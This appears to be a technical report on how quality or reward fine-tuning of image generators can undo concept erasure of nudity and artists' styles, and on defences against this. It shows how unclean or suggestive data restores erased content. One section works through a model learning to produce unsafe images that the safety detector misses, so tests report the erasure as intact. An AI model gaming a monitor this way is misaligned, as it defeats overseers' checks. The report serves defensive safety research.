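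*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) questions the divergence measure. In its experiment, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability and more of the base model's internal circuits than the supervised model did, even though its outputs had diverged further. In an erased generator, keeping those circuits could help preserve the erasure or help undo it, since the circuits that draw the concept may survive along with those that suppress it.

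Tests on the safety training of language models are closer to erasure, because they also concern a model's refusal to produce something. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, maintained or improved safety on five sets of adversarial prompts. It also cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning eroded safety. Whether a proof is correct has little to do with whether a model refuses harmful requests, but a beauty score can depend directly on the erased concept. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests, for example, PickScore's gradient removed people's clothing.

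*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), by contrast, found that reinforcement learning often restored general abilities that a LLaMA language model had lost during supervised fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the score fell from 80 to 70 during supervised fine-tuning and returned to 80 after reinforcement learning. On CommonsenseQA, it fell from 81 to 62 and recovered only to 69. ESD also uses training to remove something a model could do, so this is the nearest language-model parallel to relearning an erased concept. But the lost abilities helped the language model answer questions, while an erased concept may not help an image generator earn a quality reward.

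### Forgetting and recovery in image generators

Image generators seem to forget little under reinforcement learning, at least on the skills researchers have checked. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared the ordinary Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a public version trained with Flow-GRPO, using a reward for correct objects, colours, counts and positions. The comparison used 553 prompts that were not in the training set, with the same 32 starting noises for each model. The trained model did worse by more than 10 percentage points on only one prompt. However, these prompts test the abilities that the reward encouraged, so they are an easy test of forgetting.

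*Flow-DPPO* (2026) tested models on prompts outside the rewarded task. Its training method limits how far each update can change the model's output. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 dev usually stayed closer to their starting points with this method than with Flow-GRPO, and their PickScore, CLIP and HPSv2 scores on other kinds of prompts fell less. This fits the link between divergence and forgetting reported by Shenfeld and colleagues, but the scores measure quality and prompt-following, and neither model had had a concept erased.

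Zhang and Liu's results also show that reward training can make a model produce images that it otherwise almost never produces. For prompts such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the ordinary model got the arrangement right in 16% of images and the trained model in 94%. On the 31 of these prompts where the ordinary model failed all 32 attempts, the trained model succeeded 93% of the time, about as often as on prompts that the ordinary model sometimes got right.

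Zhang and Liu attribute this to weights that many prompts share, because selecting the best of each prompt's own images can't explain it. If the model ignores words like "left" in every prompt, successes on some prompts can correct the fault on others. They argue that this requires a common cause of failure, some successes to learn from, and enough such prompts in the training mix. In their own controlled runs, training on up to 26,000 generated images mostly made existing successes more frequent. Prompts with no earlier successes began to improve only after training had used between 44,000 and 78,000 images for positional prompts.

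An erasure could meet these conditions. Suppressing nudity or the likenesses of 100 celebrities affects many prompts. If the erased content occasionally appears and scores well, training on the reward could weaken the suppression even on prompts where that content never appears. A run of 20,000 images, the length used for some of the DDPO results, might be too short for this. The comparison is limited because GenEval's reward directly counts a wrong arrangement as a failure, while a quality reward does not count the absence of Van Gogh's style as one.

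A different example from Zhang and Liu may be a better guide to how reward training affects a single erased name. The ordinary model interpreted "a purple bear" as a toy, which the automatic judge rejected. Training with a KL penalty kept that interpretation, while training without the penalty led the model to draw an animal, as the judge required. UCE's erasure of Van Gogh also changes how the model interprets a name. A KL penalty measured from the erased model could preserve that change, as long as the training prompts include the name.

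### Staying close to an erased model

The case for reinforcement learning depends on what "close" means. Erasure methods try to change a model's response to one concept while leaving everything else alone. If they succeed, the erased model $p_E$ and the original $p_O$ give nearly the same images for ordinary training prompts $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_E(\cdot\mid c)\,\Vert\,p_O(\cdot\mid c))\big]\approx 0$$

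Shenfeld and colleagues' measure would then predict almost no forgetting, even for a model that had returned to the original and lost the whole erasure. The more precise the erasure, the less the measure can detect its loss. An erasure that damaged ordinary pictures would leave a larger gap between the erased model and the original, but part of that gap would be damage that quality training rewards the model for repairing.

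Even on prompts where the concept can appear, a small divergence allows a large relative change. Raising the concept from 1% to 10% of a prompt's images, with everything else in proportion, costs a KL divergence of

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.99}\approx 0.14$$

Training a model to drop the less attractive half of its pictures shifts its output distribution by a KL divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Making the erased concept appear ten times as often takes about a fifth of the shift needed for this modest improvement in quality.

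Small changes to the weights can also undo an erasure. *Robust Concept Erasure* showed this for several erasure methods using brief LoRA training. That training was supervised fine-tuning on the erased style itself, so the result does not show that reward training would also move a model back towards its original behaviour.

Supervised fine-tuning trains on outside pictures with a denoising loss, which pulls an erased model back towards the original. Reinforcement learning lacks this pull, so it will probably restore less of the erased concept, provided that the concept's return would not raise the reward and the KL penalty is measured from the erased model. If the reward favours the concept, training on the model's own output amplifies the concept rather than protecting against its return.

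## How the cleanliness of the data changes the outcome

Images of an erased concept can enter a generator's training through the collection that trained the original model, the images or prompts used in later training, and the human votes that trained the reward model. Developers can filter the data at each point, but "clean" means only that a particular filter found nothing. When Friedrich and colleagues ran four automatic judges over the same 7.94 million images, the strictest flagged 12.8% as unsafe and the most lenient 1.2%.

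The cleanliness of the images used in later training has the largest measured effect. Cleaning the original collection helps less, and nobody appears to have measured the effect of cleaning the votes.

### The original collection

Friedrich and colleagues trained the same flow model from scratch seven times, each time on a different collection of AI-generated images. The first collection contained everything they had gathered, of which the judge LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% as unsafe. The second left out the flagged images, two others duplicated them, and the remaining three were smaller. Each model generated 10,000 images, which LlavaGuard also judged. They then fine-tuned every model on Alchemist, a set of about 3,000 attractive pictures in which none of the four judges found anything unsafe.

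| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs after Alchemist | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 7.8 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 4.0 |
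| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% | 9.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training data, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the collection held 7.9 million images and 26.2% when it held one million. Repeating the unsafe images more often had little effect. In another model, trained on data with 0.6% unsafe images, doubling the length of training raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

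Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. With the unsafe share $p$ and the output rate $q$ both in per cent, it is

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

By this curve, halving the unsafe share from 9.6% to 4.8% lowers unsafe outputs by only 0.9 points, while reducing it from 1.2% to 0.1% lowers them by 4.7 points. A filter therefore has to be thorough, though not perfect, to help much. These estimates are rough because the curve overstates the rate of unsafe outputs at the 1.2% share by 1.3 points, and the lowest non-zero share tested was 0.6%.

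The benefit of cleaner data also differs between kinds of content. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images and nudity 27.9%. Removing all the unsafe images lowered the share of outputs with weapons from 3.7% to 2.9%, and the share with nudity from 4.5% to 2.7%.

### What Alchemist did to the filtered models

Friedrich and colleagues had not erased any concepts from these models, so the rise after supervised fine-tuning on Alchemist is not relearning. The cleanest model also had no suppression for the training to remove. They note that they did not test reinforcement learning.

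Nine in ten of the test prompts were adversarial, meaning they were intended to provoke unsafe images. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model produced between 0.5% and 1.5% unsafe images before fine-tuning, however dirty its training data. The paper gives only overall rates for the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether someone using ordinary prompts would notice any change.

They suspect that training on attractive pictures makes a model more capable and realistic in general, which raises the unsafe rate whatever the pictures show. Their comparison of 17 open models fits this, since newer models produced more unsafe images, by about six percentage points a year. But those models also differ in their data and safeguards, and some of the other results suggest different explanations:

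- During the original training, the cleanest model's unsafe rate fell from 33.5% at step 25,000 to 15.6% at step 100,000. A more capable model doesn't always get a higher unsafe rate.
- Alchemist contains real images, whereas the original collections were synthetic. A model trained from scratch on 1.5 million filtered real photographs had an unsafe rate of 23.1%, not far below the 25.3% that the cleanest model reached after Alchemist.
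- When they repeated the full 20,000 steps of fine-tuning on a related model, its pictures broke down into artefacts that LlavaGuard flagged. Damage of this kind probably doesn't explain the main result, because 1,000 steps were enough to raise the cleanest model by the same 8.7 points.

It is also uncertain whether the cleanest of the four large models lost the most, as the table suggests. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned one trained copy per collection. When they retrained the cleanest model with other random seeds and varied the starting noise, its unsafe rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. That spread would be large enough to hide the differences between the rises. However, their figures for the first training seed exactly repeat those for the first noise seed, which looks like a copying error. A separate retraining also reproduced the original rate to within 0.4 points.

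The useful comparison for a developer is between the filtered collection and the unfiltered one, which naturally contains 1.2% unsafe content. Filtering lowered unsafe outputs by 4.0 points before Alchemist but by only 1.3 points after it. Most of this benefit disappeared even though the training set was entirely safe.

Filtering also leaves some unsafe output that reward training could amplify. Friedrich and colleagues drew 16 images from the cleanest model for each of 256 test prompts. For 57% of the prompts, none of the images were unsafe; for 2%, all were; and for 40%, only some were. Selecting images by score could make the largest difference in that last group, if unsafe images happened to score well. A prompt with no unsafe image in 16 attempts could still produce one up to 17% of the time, at 95% confidence.

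The text encoder has its own training data, which filtering the images doesn't affect. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to ignore unsafe meanings, cut the cleanest model's rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. A short round of Alchemist training then raised this version's rate by about nine points as well, but the model remained safer than the one with the ordinary encoder.

### Clean and unclean images in later training

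Experiments on erased models show a much larger difference between clean and unclean data. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, erased nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 in six ways, then fine-tuned each model on three small sets of images made with FLUX.1. The clean set showed dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees. The other two showed only naked women, one set generated from a single prompt and the other from five. The tests compared ordinary erasures with their own method, which prepares a model to resist such training.

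The table shows the share of images with nudity for the ordinary erasures, before fine-tuning and after 300 steps. The test prompts came from a set that tends to provoke nudity, and the original model produced it in 97.2% of images. In the ESD rows, the number is the erasure strength.

| Erasure | Before | Clean set | Nude set, one prompt | Nude set, five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, 1 | 6.3% | 14.8% | 53.5% | 34.5% |
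| ESD-u, 3 | 3.5% | 6.3% | 35.9% | 33.8% |
| ESD on all weights, 3 | 6.3% | 14.8% | 59.9% | 55.6% |
| SDD | 1.4% | 18.3% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 26.8% | 57.7% | 36.6% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 7.7% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Average | 6.6% | 14.8% | 47.2% | 39.6% |

On average, the clean set undid about 9% of the erasure, and the two nude sets undid 45% and 36%. With the clean set, the average reached 12.3% by step 50 and 14.4% by step 100, then barely changed, while with the nude set from one prompt it was still rising at step 300.

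The individual rows are less reliable than the averages. All the rates are multiples of 1/142, so the rise for the stronger ESD-u is probably from five images to nine. Across all six methods, the clean set raised the count from 56 images to 126, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But Gao and colleagues did not fine-tune the original model on the clean set, so part of this rise may be unrelated to the erasure.

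These sets are also extremes. Nobody who wants better-looking pictures would train on nudes alone, and a real quality set would probably include people. A more common problem is a large set containing a few unwanted images that the filter missed. Training for 5,000 steps on a set with 1% nudes involves roughly as many nude examples as 50 steps on nudes alone, which raised average nudity to between 27% and 29%. But the other 99% of the images might counteract those examples. Friedrich and colleagues' finding that the share matters more than the number also suggests a smaller effect, though it comes from long training runs and may not apply to short ones.

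### Data that pass the filter

A training set can undo an erasure even if it contains no images of the erased concept. *Safety Alignment Backfires* gives the clearest example, with a set of Danbooru drawings, some of them suggestive but none showing nudity. After the researchers used these drawings to fine-tune all the weights of a model from which ESD had erased nudity, the share of images with exposed body parts rose from 24% to 71% on prompts that explicitly name nudity. The original model reached 77% after fine-tuning on the same drawings, so almost all of the erasure had been undone for these prompts.

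The damage extended to harmless prompts. The same paper includes prompts that describe people without asking for nudity, and gives these shares of images with exposed body parts:

| Model | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 12% | 12% | 23% |
| ESD, all weights | 1% | 3% | 11% | 9% |
| SDD, all weights | 0% | 1% | 3% | 6% |

After training on Naruto drawings, which show clothed people, the ESD model produced detected nudity at almost the original model's rate. The researchers warn that their detector sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for breasts, so a change of two or three points means little, but a rise from 1% to 11% is harder to explain by these errors.

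In Friedrich and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, the dirtiness of the training data made no difference on harmless prompts. The two studies use different models and detectors, and they vary different things. One possible reason for the different results is that Stable Diffusion v1.4 was trained on unfiltered web images and often generated exposed bodies when prompts didn't ask for them, a tendency that erasure had only suppressed.

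A developer who wants clean data for later training therefore has to decide how broadly to filter out pictures related to the erased concept. Removing suggestive pictures as well as nudes would probably preserve more of the erasure. Removing all pictures of people would probably preserve even more, but that is useless to someone who wants better portraits.

### Small and large training sets

*Safety Alignment Backfires* found that training on fewer clean images limited the eventual damage to the erasure but gave no protection early on. The paper tested ESD and SDD models trained on between 5 and 848 of the Pokémon drawings. With the larger sets, the share of unsafe images tended to keep rising during training, and it reached about 70% in some SDD runs. With the smaller sets, the erasure weakened quickly in the first steps and then stabilised.

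The researchers suggest that a larger set introduces more varied features, which disturb more of the suppression. Repetition could also explain the difference. Over the same number of steps, a model trains on each picture in a set of five about 170 times as often as on each picture in the set of 848. It may soon memorise the five, after which further training would change its weights little. The experiment can't separate the effects of variety and repetition.

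Training on as few as five pictures can counteract concept erasure. In one experiment, researchers trained two LoRAs on the same five photographs of sneakers, one attached to a model with nudity erased and the other attached to the original model. They then attached each LoRA to the original model and generated images. With the first LoRA, 62% of the images were harmful, compared with 32% with the second. Because the photographs were the same, the first LoRA must have learned to counteract the erasure while it was learning about sneakers.

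These results come from supervised fine-tuning. Reward training has no direct equivalent to the size of an image set, because the model generates new images in every round. The closest equivalents are the number and variety of the prompts. If variety is what disturbs the suppression, a long and varied prompt list could carry a similar risk, but nobody appears to have tested this on an erased model.

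### The votes behind the reward model

In reward training, unclean data can also affect the generator through the reward model. One way to look for this is to train the same generator with each of two reward models built from different votes. Jena and colleagues did this with PickScore and HPSv2, using Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the larger SDXL, neither of which had any concepts erased. For both reward models, they backpropagated directly through the last denoising step and used 50,000 prompts from PickScore's dataset.

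Jena and colleagues compared the results on reward, variety, fit to the prompt and users' preferences, but gave no figures for unsafe images. Such figures would also need careful interpretation, because the two reward models score images on different scales, so the same KL weight can give one more influence over the generator.

Abdel Magid and colleagues found that unsafe images increased more when their noise search used PickScore than when it used the other reward models. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, training directly on the votes used to train PickScore had a much smaller effect. Neither result shows that unclean votes are the cause. PickScore and HPSv2 also differ in their voters, instructions and images.

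A proper test would train the same reward model twice, once on all the votes and once without any vote that involved an unsafe image. No such comparison appears to exist, but a simple model shows what to expect. Suppose that the score is $w\cdot f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is a fixed embedding of the image and $w$ a list of learned weights. Each vote pairs a preferred image with a rejected one. Training on the usual preference loss moves $w$ along the difference between their embeddings, so after training

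$$w=w_0+\sum_i a_i\,(f_i^{+}-f_i^{-}),\qquad a_i\ge 0$$

where $w_0$ is the starting value. Let $v$ be the change in the embedding when the erased concept appears in a picture. The concept's reward edge is then

$$d=w\cdot v=w_0\cdot v+\sum_i a_i\,(f_i^{+}-f_i^{-})\cdot v$$

Cleaning the votes deletes the terms in which one image shows the concept. The remaining terms still add to the concept's edge wherever voters preferred something that resembles it. For example, votes for smooth skin in clothed portraits could raise the score of nudity, and votes for thick brushwork could raise the score of Van Gogh's style. Cleaning also doesn't change the starting value $w_0$, which may come from an earlier model such as CLIP.

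Deleting votes can even raise the reward model's score for the concept. This happens if voters mostly rejected images of the concept, because their votes had lowered its score. ImageReward's annotators, for example, considered whether each image was harmless, so removing every comparison that includes an unsafe picture would discard much of what the reward model learned about safety from their votes. Before deleting votes, a developer therefore needs to know whether voters mostly preferred or rejected images of the concept.

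### Clean prompts in reward training

In most kinds of reward training, the developer can filter the prompts, but the model being trained generates the images. If the model generates the erased concept from a clean prompt, that image enters the training data.

Clean prompts make this rarer. Suppose that in a hypothetical run of 20,000 images, one prompt in 200 still names the concept, and the erased model shows the concept in 20% of images for those prompts and 0.01% for the rest. The run would then contain about 20 examples from the prompts that name the concept and 2 from all the others. With the reward edge of 0.5 and KL weight of 0.1 used earlier, ideal training would raise the 20% rate to 97%, but the 0.01% rate only to 1.5%. Removing those few prompts would therefore prevent most of the amplification.

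Clean prompts offer less protection when the reward model gives higher scores to images containing the erased concept. In the noise search, following PickScore's gradient produced nudity even from harmless prompts. A text filter may also miss prompts that imply a concept without naming it, such as a request for a life-drawing class.

Filtering the concept's name out of the training prompts also removes a safeguard. The KL penalty acts only on prompts used in training, so a penalty measured from the erased model no longer keeps the response to that name close to the erased model's.

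With some training methods, the prompt list does not fully determine the model's input. To keep images varied, Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, add random noise to each prompt's embedding, mostly in the early denoising steps that determine the general content of the image. A clean prompt could then occasionally act like a similar prompt that the filter would have removed. They did not test erased models or measure unsafe content, so the size of this risk is unknown.

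The closest equivalent to cleaning an image set is to check the generated images and discard any in which a detector finds the concept. If the detector catches 87% of the images that show the concept, the other 13% are still used in training, and if they score well, the model learns to draw the concept in the ways that the detector misses. Liu and colleagues use a different selection rule, again to preserve variety. For each prompt, they generate twice as many images as they need and train on a half chosen to lie close together. This rule might discard a lone image of an erased concept but keep such images once they became common.

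Developers don't control all of these points equally. Someone who adapts a published model can't clean its original training data and usually takes the reward model as it is. They can choose the prompts and any images for later training, and the experiments on erased models suggest that this choice matters a lot. But training on the clean sets still weakened most of the erasures, so cleaning the data doesn't replace testing for the erased concept afterward.

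## Training for quality without losing the erasure

Training on clean data slows the return of an erased concept but doesn't reliably stop it. A developer can also prepare the erased model before quality training, change the reward or the gradient during it, or restore the erasure afterwards.

### Simulating later fine-tuning during erasure

Meta-Unlearning, proposed by Gao and colleagues, simulates future fine-tuning while erasing the concept. Each training step first computes the gradient of an ordinary erasure loss, such as ESD's. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures of the concept and scores the copy with a "meta objective." Backpropagating through the simulated fine-tuning gives the gradient of that score with respect to the starting weights, and the update combines the two gradients. For UCE and RECE, which have no training loop, the simulation runs as a second stage after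 the edit.

Let $L_F$ be the denoising loss on pictures of the concept, $L_K$ the loss on pictures the model should keep, and $\theta'$ the copy's weights after the simulated fine-tuning. The method minimises

$$L_{\text{meta}}=-L_F(\theta')-\zeta\,[L_K(\theta')-L_K(\theta)]$$

The first term favours starting weights from which the copy still draws the concept badly. The second favours weights from which learning the concept also damages harmless pictures. When the simulation takes a single step of size $\tau$, this is approximately

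$$L_{\text{meta}}\approx -L_F(\theta)+\tau\lVert\nabla L_F\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,\nabla L_F\cdot\nabla L_K$$

Reducing the squared gradient limits how much the first steps of training on the concept change the model. When the last product is negative, the two gradients conflict, so a step that restores nudity makes the model worse at related things such as skin.

The table gives the share of images with nudity, averaged across the six erasure methods. The nude set is the one generated from a single prompt.

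| Erasure and later training | Before | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean set | 6.6% | 12.3% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 14.8% |
| Meta-Unlearning, clean set | 0.9% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary, nude set | 6.6% | 29.5% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 47.2% |
| Meta-Unlearning, nude set | 0.9% | 9.6% | 17.5% | 23.6% | 32.3% |

On the clean set, Meta-Unlearning halved the rise in nudity, from 8.2 points to 4.1. On the nude set, it mainly delayed the return of nudity, which was still rising at step 300. Part of its advantage comes from a lower starting rate, which may not be reliable. When Gao and colleagues varied the method's settings for ESD-u, the fully trained versions started at 6.3% to 7.0%, no better than ordinary ESD-u.

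The method barely reduces image quality before fine-tuning, with an average FID of 19.1 compared with 19.0 for the ordinary erasures. Its effect on later quality training is less clear. Gao and colleagues show sample pictures to argue that clean fine-tuning leaves the model intact, but their clean set contains no people. When they instead fine-tuned a model on nudes and prompted it for "woman", the picture had no human features after one step. By step 12 the model could draw women again, though poorly. A developer who trains on portraits might cause some of the same damage, because portraits and nudes share many features.

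All these tests used supervised fine-tuning. In reward training, the lower starting rate would help, but not enough if the reward strongly favours the concept. With the earlier reward edge of 0.5 and KL weight of 0.1, ideal training would raise a starting rate of 0.9% to 58%, and one of 6.6% to 91%. The built-in damage may also be a weaker deterrent. The loss used to fine-tune on nudes ignores harm to other pictures, but a reward model would score damaged pictures low, so training would tend to restore the concept without the damage. If the concept returns through changes to shared weights, the flatter loss might slow its return, as it did on the clean set. But if the KL penalty uses the original model as its reference, it pulls the model towards the old response throughout training, so a delay would help little.

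ResAlign also builds later fine-tuning into the erasure objective. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, treat the fine-tuned weights as the solution of an optimisation problem and use a Moreau envelope to estimate how that solution depends on the starting weights. In its textbook form, a Moreau envelope replaces a loss $L$ at the weights $\theta$ by

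$$\min_{\phi}\Big[L(\phi)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert^2\Big]$$

The minimising $\phi$ approximates the weights that fine-tuning would reach from $\theta$, and $\lambda$ controls how far $\phi$ can move from $\theta$. ResAlign can estimate how $\phi$ changes with $\theta$ from the conditions that $\phi$ satisfies at the minimum, so unlike Meta-Unlearning, it doesn't need to backpropagate through every fine-tuning step. It also varies the simulated fine-tuning so that the protection isn't specific to one kind of fine-tuning.

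Li and colleagues report that ResAlign kept models safer than earlier erasure methods did across many datasets and fine-tuning methods, while preserving harmless generation. The abstract doesn't mention reward training. In principle, a developer could put reward training inside the simulation, but every simulated run would have to generate and score images, which would take far more compute than a few denoising steps.

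### A reward that penalises the concept

During reward training, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a detector finds the erased concept in a generated image. The two main examples of this method use such rewards to erase a concept, but their formulas can also be used to preserve an existing erasure.

*ForceForget* trains Stable Diffusion v1.4 with DDPO on four prompts: "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". A classifier gives each image a neutral score $n$ and a pornography score $p$, which make up the safety reward:

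$$r_{\text{safe}}=n-2p$$

A second reward keeps the images meaningful. A captioning model describes the image, a filter deletes sexual words from the caption, and CLIP measures how well the image matches what remains. CLIP also compares the image with the phrase "a photo of person wearing cloth". The total reward is an equally weighted sum of the safety and matching rewards, each scaled from 0 to 1. Training changes only a LoRA and a small added layer that processes the last four of the prompt's 77 text tokens.

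On the 4,703 prompts used to test ESD, detections of exposed body parts fell from 810 to 38, compared with 133 for ESD. FID worsened from 19.6 to 26.7, compared with 23.6 for ESD, and some harmless pictures were visibly degraded. Training took 12 GPU hours.

The results also vary erratically with the weights. On prompts about sexual content, 98.0% of images contained no nudity when the two rewards had equal weight. The share fell to 91.4% when matching had twice the weight of safety, and to 82.0% when safety had twice the weight of matching. Since the safety reward alone reached 96.1% in another test, the 82.0% probably reflects variation between runs. A developer who copied this reward would need to check every run.

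*FlowErase-RL* uses two rewards and switches between them. For prompts that contain nudity, the reward is the same classifier's $n-2p$ plus the CLIP match with a version of the prompt without nudity. For unrelated prompts, it is

$$r_{\text{keep}}=\text{CLIP}(x_0,c)-0.5\,[1-\cos(x_0,x_r)]$$

where $x_r$ is a stored reference picture for the prompt, and the cosine compares the two pictures' CLIP embeddings. Each batch goes to one of the two rewards at random. The program keeps a running average of the erasure reward. When the average reaches 0.7, the chance that a batch uses the other reward rises by five percentage points, and when it falls below 0.4, the chance drops by the same amount.

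This switching made a large difference for objects. When a model was trained to erase gas pumps without it, a classifier still recognised them in the model's images 88.8% as often as before, compared with 0% when switching was used. A developer could replace $r_{\text{keep}}$ with an aesthetic score, and the same rule would then send more batches to erasure whenever the suppression weakened.

Erasure's effect on image quality depends on the model and the number of concepts erased. Erasing nudity from FLUX.1 Schnell slightly improved FID, from 22.0 to 21.3, but erasing it from Stable Diffusion v1.4 worsened FID from 34.9 to 56.4. Erasing one object from FLUX.1 gave an FID of 38.9, and erasing ten gave 75.1. After five were erased, the model drew the remaining objects 71.3% as often as before. *FlowErase-RL* also lists heavy computing needs and less varied images as limitations.

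Neither paper tests whether such a penalty would preserve an erasure during later quality training, and neither do Kumar and colleagues. The formulas suggest that a penalty larger than the extra reward the concept earns would reverse the amplification. Group normalisation would then help the developer, because it magnifies even a slightly lower score for a flagged image.

A detector penalty acts only on images that the model generates during training. If no training prompt produces the concept, the detector has nothing to penalize, so it can't counteract changes to shared weights that could bring the concept back. *ForceForget* and *FlowErase-RL* avoid this by training on prompts that ask for the concept. A developer would have to mix such prompts into the quality prompts. If the KL penalty pulls towards the original, unerased model, the detector penalty opposes that pull but doesn't remove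 it.

### When the model learns to satisfy the detector

A detector penalty can drive the model towards the images that the detector misses. Suppose the reward is

$$R=r_{\text{quality}}-\mu D(x_0)$$

where $D$ is 1 for a flagged image and 0 otherwise. Take the earlier detector, which flags 87% of images with the concept and 13% of the others. Let the concept start at 1% with a reward edge of 0.5, and set $\mu=1$ and the KL weight to 0.1.

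Relative to an ordinary unflagged image, flagged images with the concept have a net edge of -0.5 and almost disappear. Missed images have an edge of 0.5 and become about 148 times as likely before rescaling. The concept's new share is

$$\frac{0.01\,(0.13e^{5}+0.87e^{-5})}{0.01\,(0.13e^{5}+0.87e^{-5})+0.99\,(0.87+0.13e^{-10})}\approx 18\%$$

The penalty helps, since the share of images with the concept would be 60% without it. But the detector now flags fewer than one image in 10,000, so anyone who tests with the same detector will conclude that the erasure is intact. Increasing $\mu$ barely changes the share, because the penalty doesn't apply to images the detector misses. If the detector missed only 1% of images with the concept, the share would be 1.7%.

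The classifier that *FlowErase-RL* uses for its reward may overlook some male nudity. The paper evaluates its results with a different classifier, NudeNet. Total detections of exposed body parts fell from 602 to 53, but detections of male genitals rose from 4 to 11. With counts this small, chance or NudeNet's own errors could also explain the rise.

The penalty also fails for any concept it leaves out. A nudity classifier does nothing to stop violence or an erased celebrity from returning. For artists' styles, *ForceForget* drops the safety reward and relies on the matching reward. A developer who has erased 100 artists would need a classifier that covers all of them, and training against many concepts at once may damage quality, as it did in the ten-object experiment.

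### Staying close to the erased model

A KL penalty with the erased model as its reference needs no detector, but it has to cover prompts that name the concept. A developer who has removed those prompts from the quality training can still use them for the penalty and give them no reward. The added loss would be

$$L_{\text{hold}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\in C}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_E(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

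where $C$ is the list of prompts that name or imply the concept and $\epsilon_E$ is the frozen erased model's prediction. For a flow model, velocities replace the noise predictions. Neither *ForceForget* nor *FlowErase-RL* tests this.

Raising the ordinary KL weight instead would be a crude way to protect the erasure, because the penalty restrains all changes alike and much of the improvement in quality would be lost. If a concept starts at 1% and has a reward edge of 0.5, keeping it from rising above 2% requires a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.1. Suppose that half of a model's ordinary pictures are attractive and that these also have an edge of 0.5. Ideal training raises their share to 99% at the lower weight but only to 67% at the higher one.

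$L_{\text{hold}}$ avoids most of this conflict because it applies only to selected prompts. It directly opposes changes through shared weights. It would also counteract a KL penalty computed against the original model, though correcting the reference is better. A developer can check the reference before training by computing the KL penalty for a prompt that names the concept. The penalty should be exactly zero, and a positive value means the reference differs from the model about to be trained.

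The main weakness of this loss is that the list $C$ can be incomplete. If it contains "nude woman" but not "life-drawing class", training can still restore nudity for the second prompt. The loss also does not prevent amplification on prompts outside the list, and it preserves any probability of generating the concept that remained after erasure. It requires two extra predictions for each noisy image and enough memory for the frozen copy.

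### Removing the part of the gradient that harms the erasure

Another approach changes the update itself. When the reward gradient $g_R$ and the gradient of the erasure loss $g_E$ have a positive inner product, the program can subtract the part of $g_R$ that lies along $g_E$:

$$g'=g_R-\frac{g_R\cdot g_E}{\lVert g_E\rVert^2}\,g_E$$

For a model with only two weights, take $g_R=(3,1)$ and $g_E=(1,1)$. Their product is 4, and the squared length of $g_E$ is 2, so

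$$g'=(3,1)-\tfrac{4}{2}(1,1)=(1,-1)$$

An ordinary step of size 0.1 raises the reward by about 1.0 and the erasure loss by 0.4. The projected step raises the reward by only 0.2 but leaves the erasure loss unchanged. The projection loses most of the reward gain here because the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. If $g_R$ were $(3,-2)$ instead, the projected gradient would be $(2.5,-2.5)$, which keeps 96% of the reward gain.

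In *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ko, Li and colleagues (2024) use a two-sided version while erasing a concept. They look for the update that best improves two losses together without making either worse. One loss measures forgetting of the concept, and the other measures performance on pictures the model should still be able to make. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, the solution is to project each one away from the other and add the results. They point out that this is the same rule as "gradient surgery", an existing method for training one network on several tasks.

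In the first example, the step that lowers the erasure loss is $(-1,-1)$. Removing its conflict with the reward gives $(0.2,-0.6)$, and adding $(1,-1)$ gives $(1.2,-1.6)$. A step of size 0.1 in this direction raises the reward by 0.2 and lowers the erasure loss by 0.04. The two-sided version can therefore repair an erasure during quality training, while the one-sided version can only keep it from weakening further.

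Ko and colleagues report no detections of exposed body parts after erasing nudity with their method, compared with 598 for the original model, 48 for ESD-u and 3 for SalUn. The match between image and prompt, which is the "alignment" in their title, scored 0.350 with their method, close to the original's 0.352, while ESD scored 0.329 and SalUn 0.305. Part of the gain comes from a more varied set of pictures to keep. A language model writes prompts about the concept and then removes the concept from each one, and the generator draws both versions. These results show that projection can reduce the damage done during erasure, but they don't cover later quality training of either kind.

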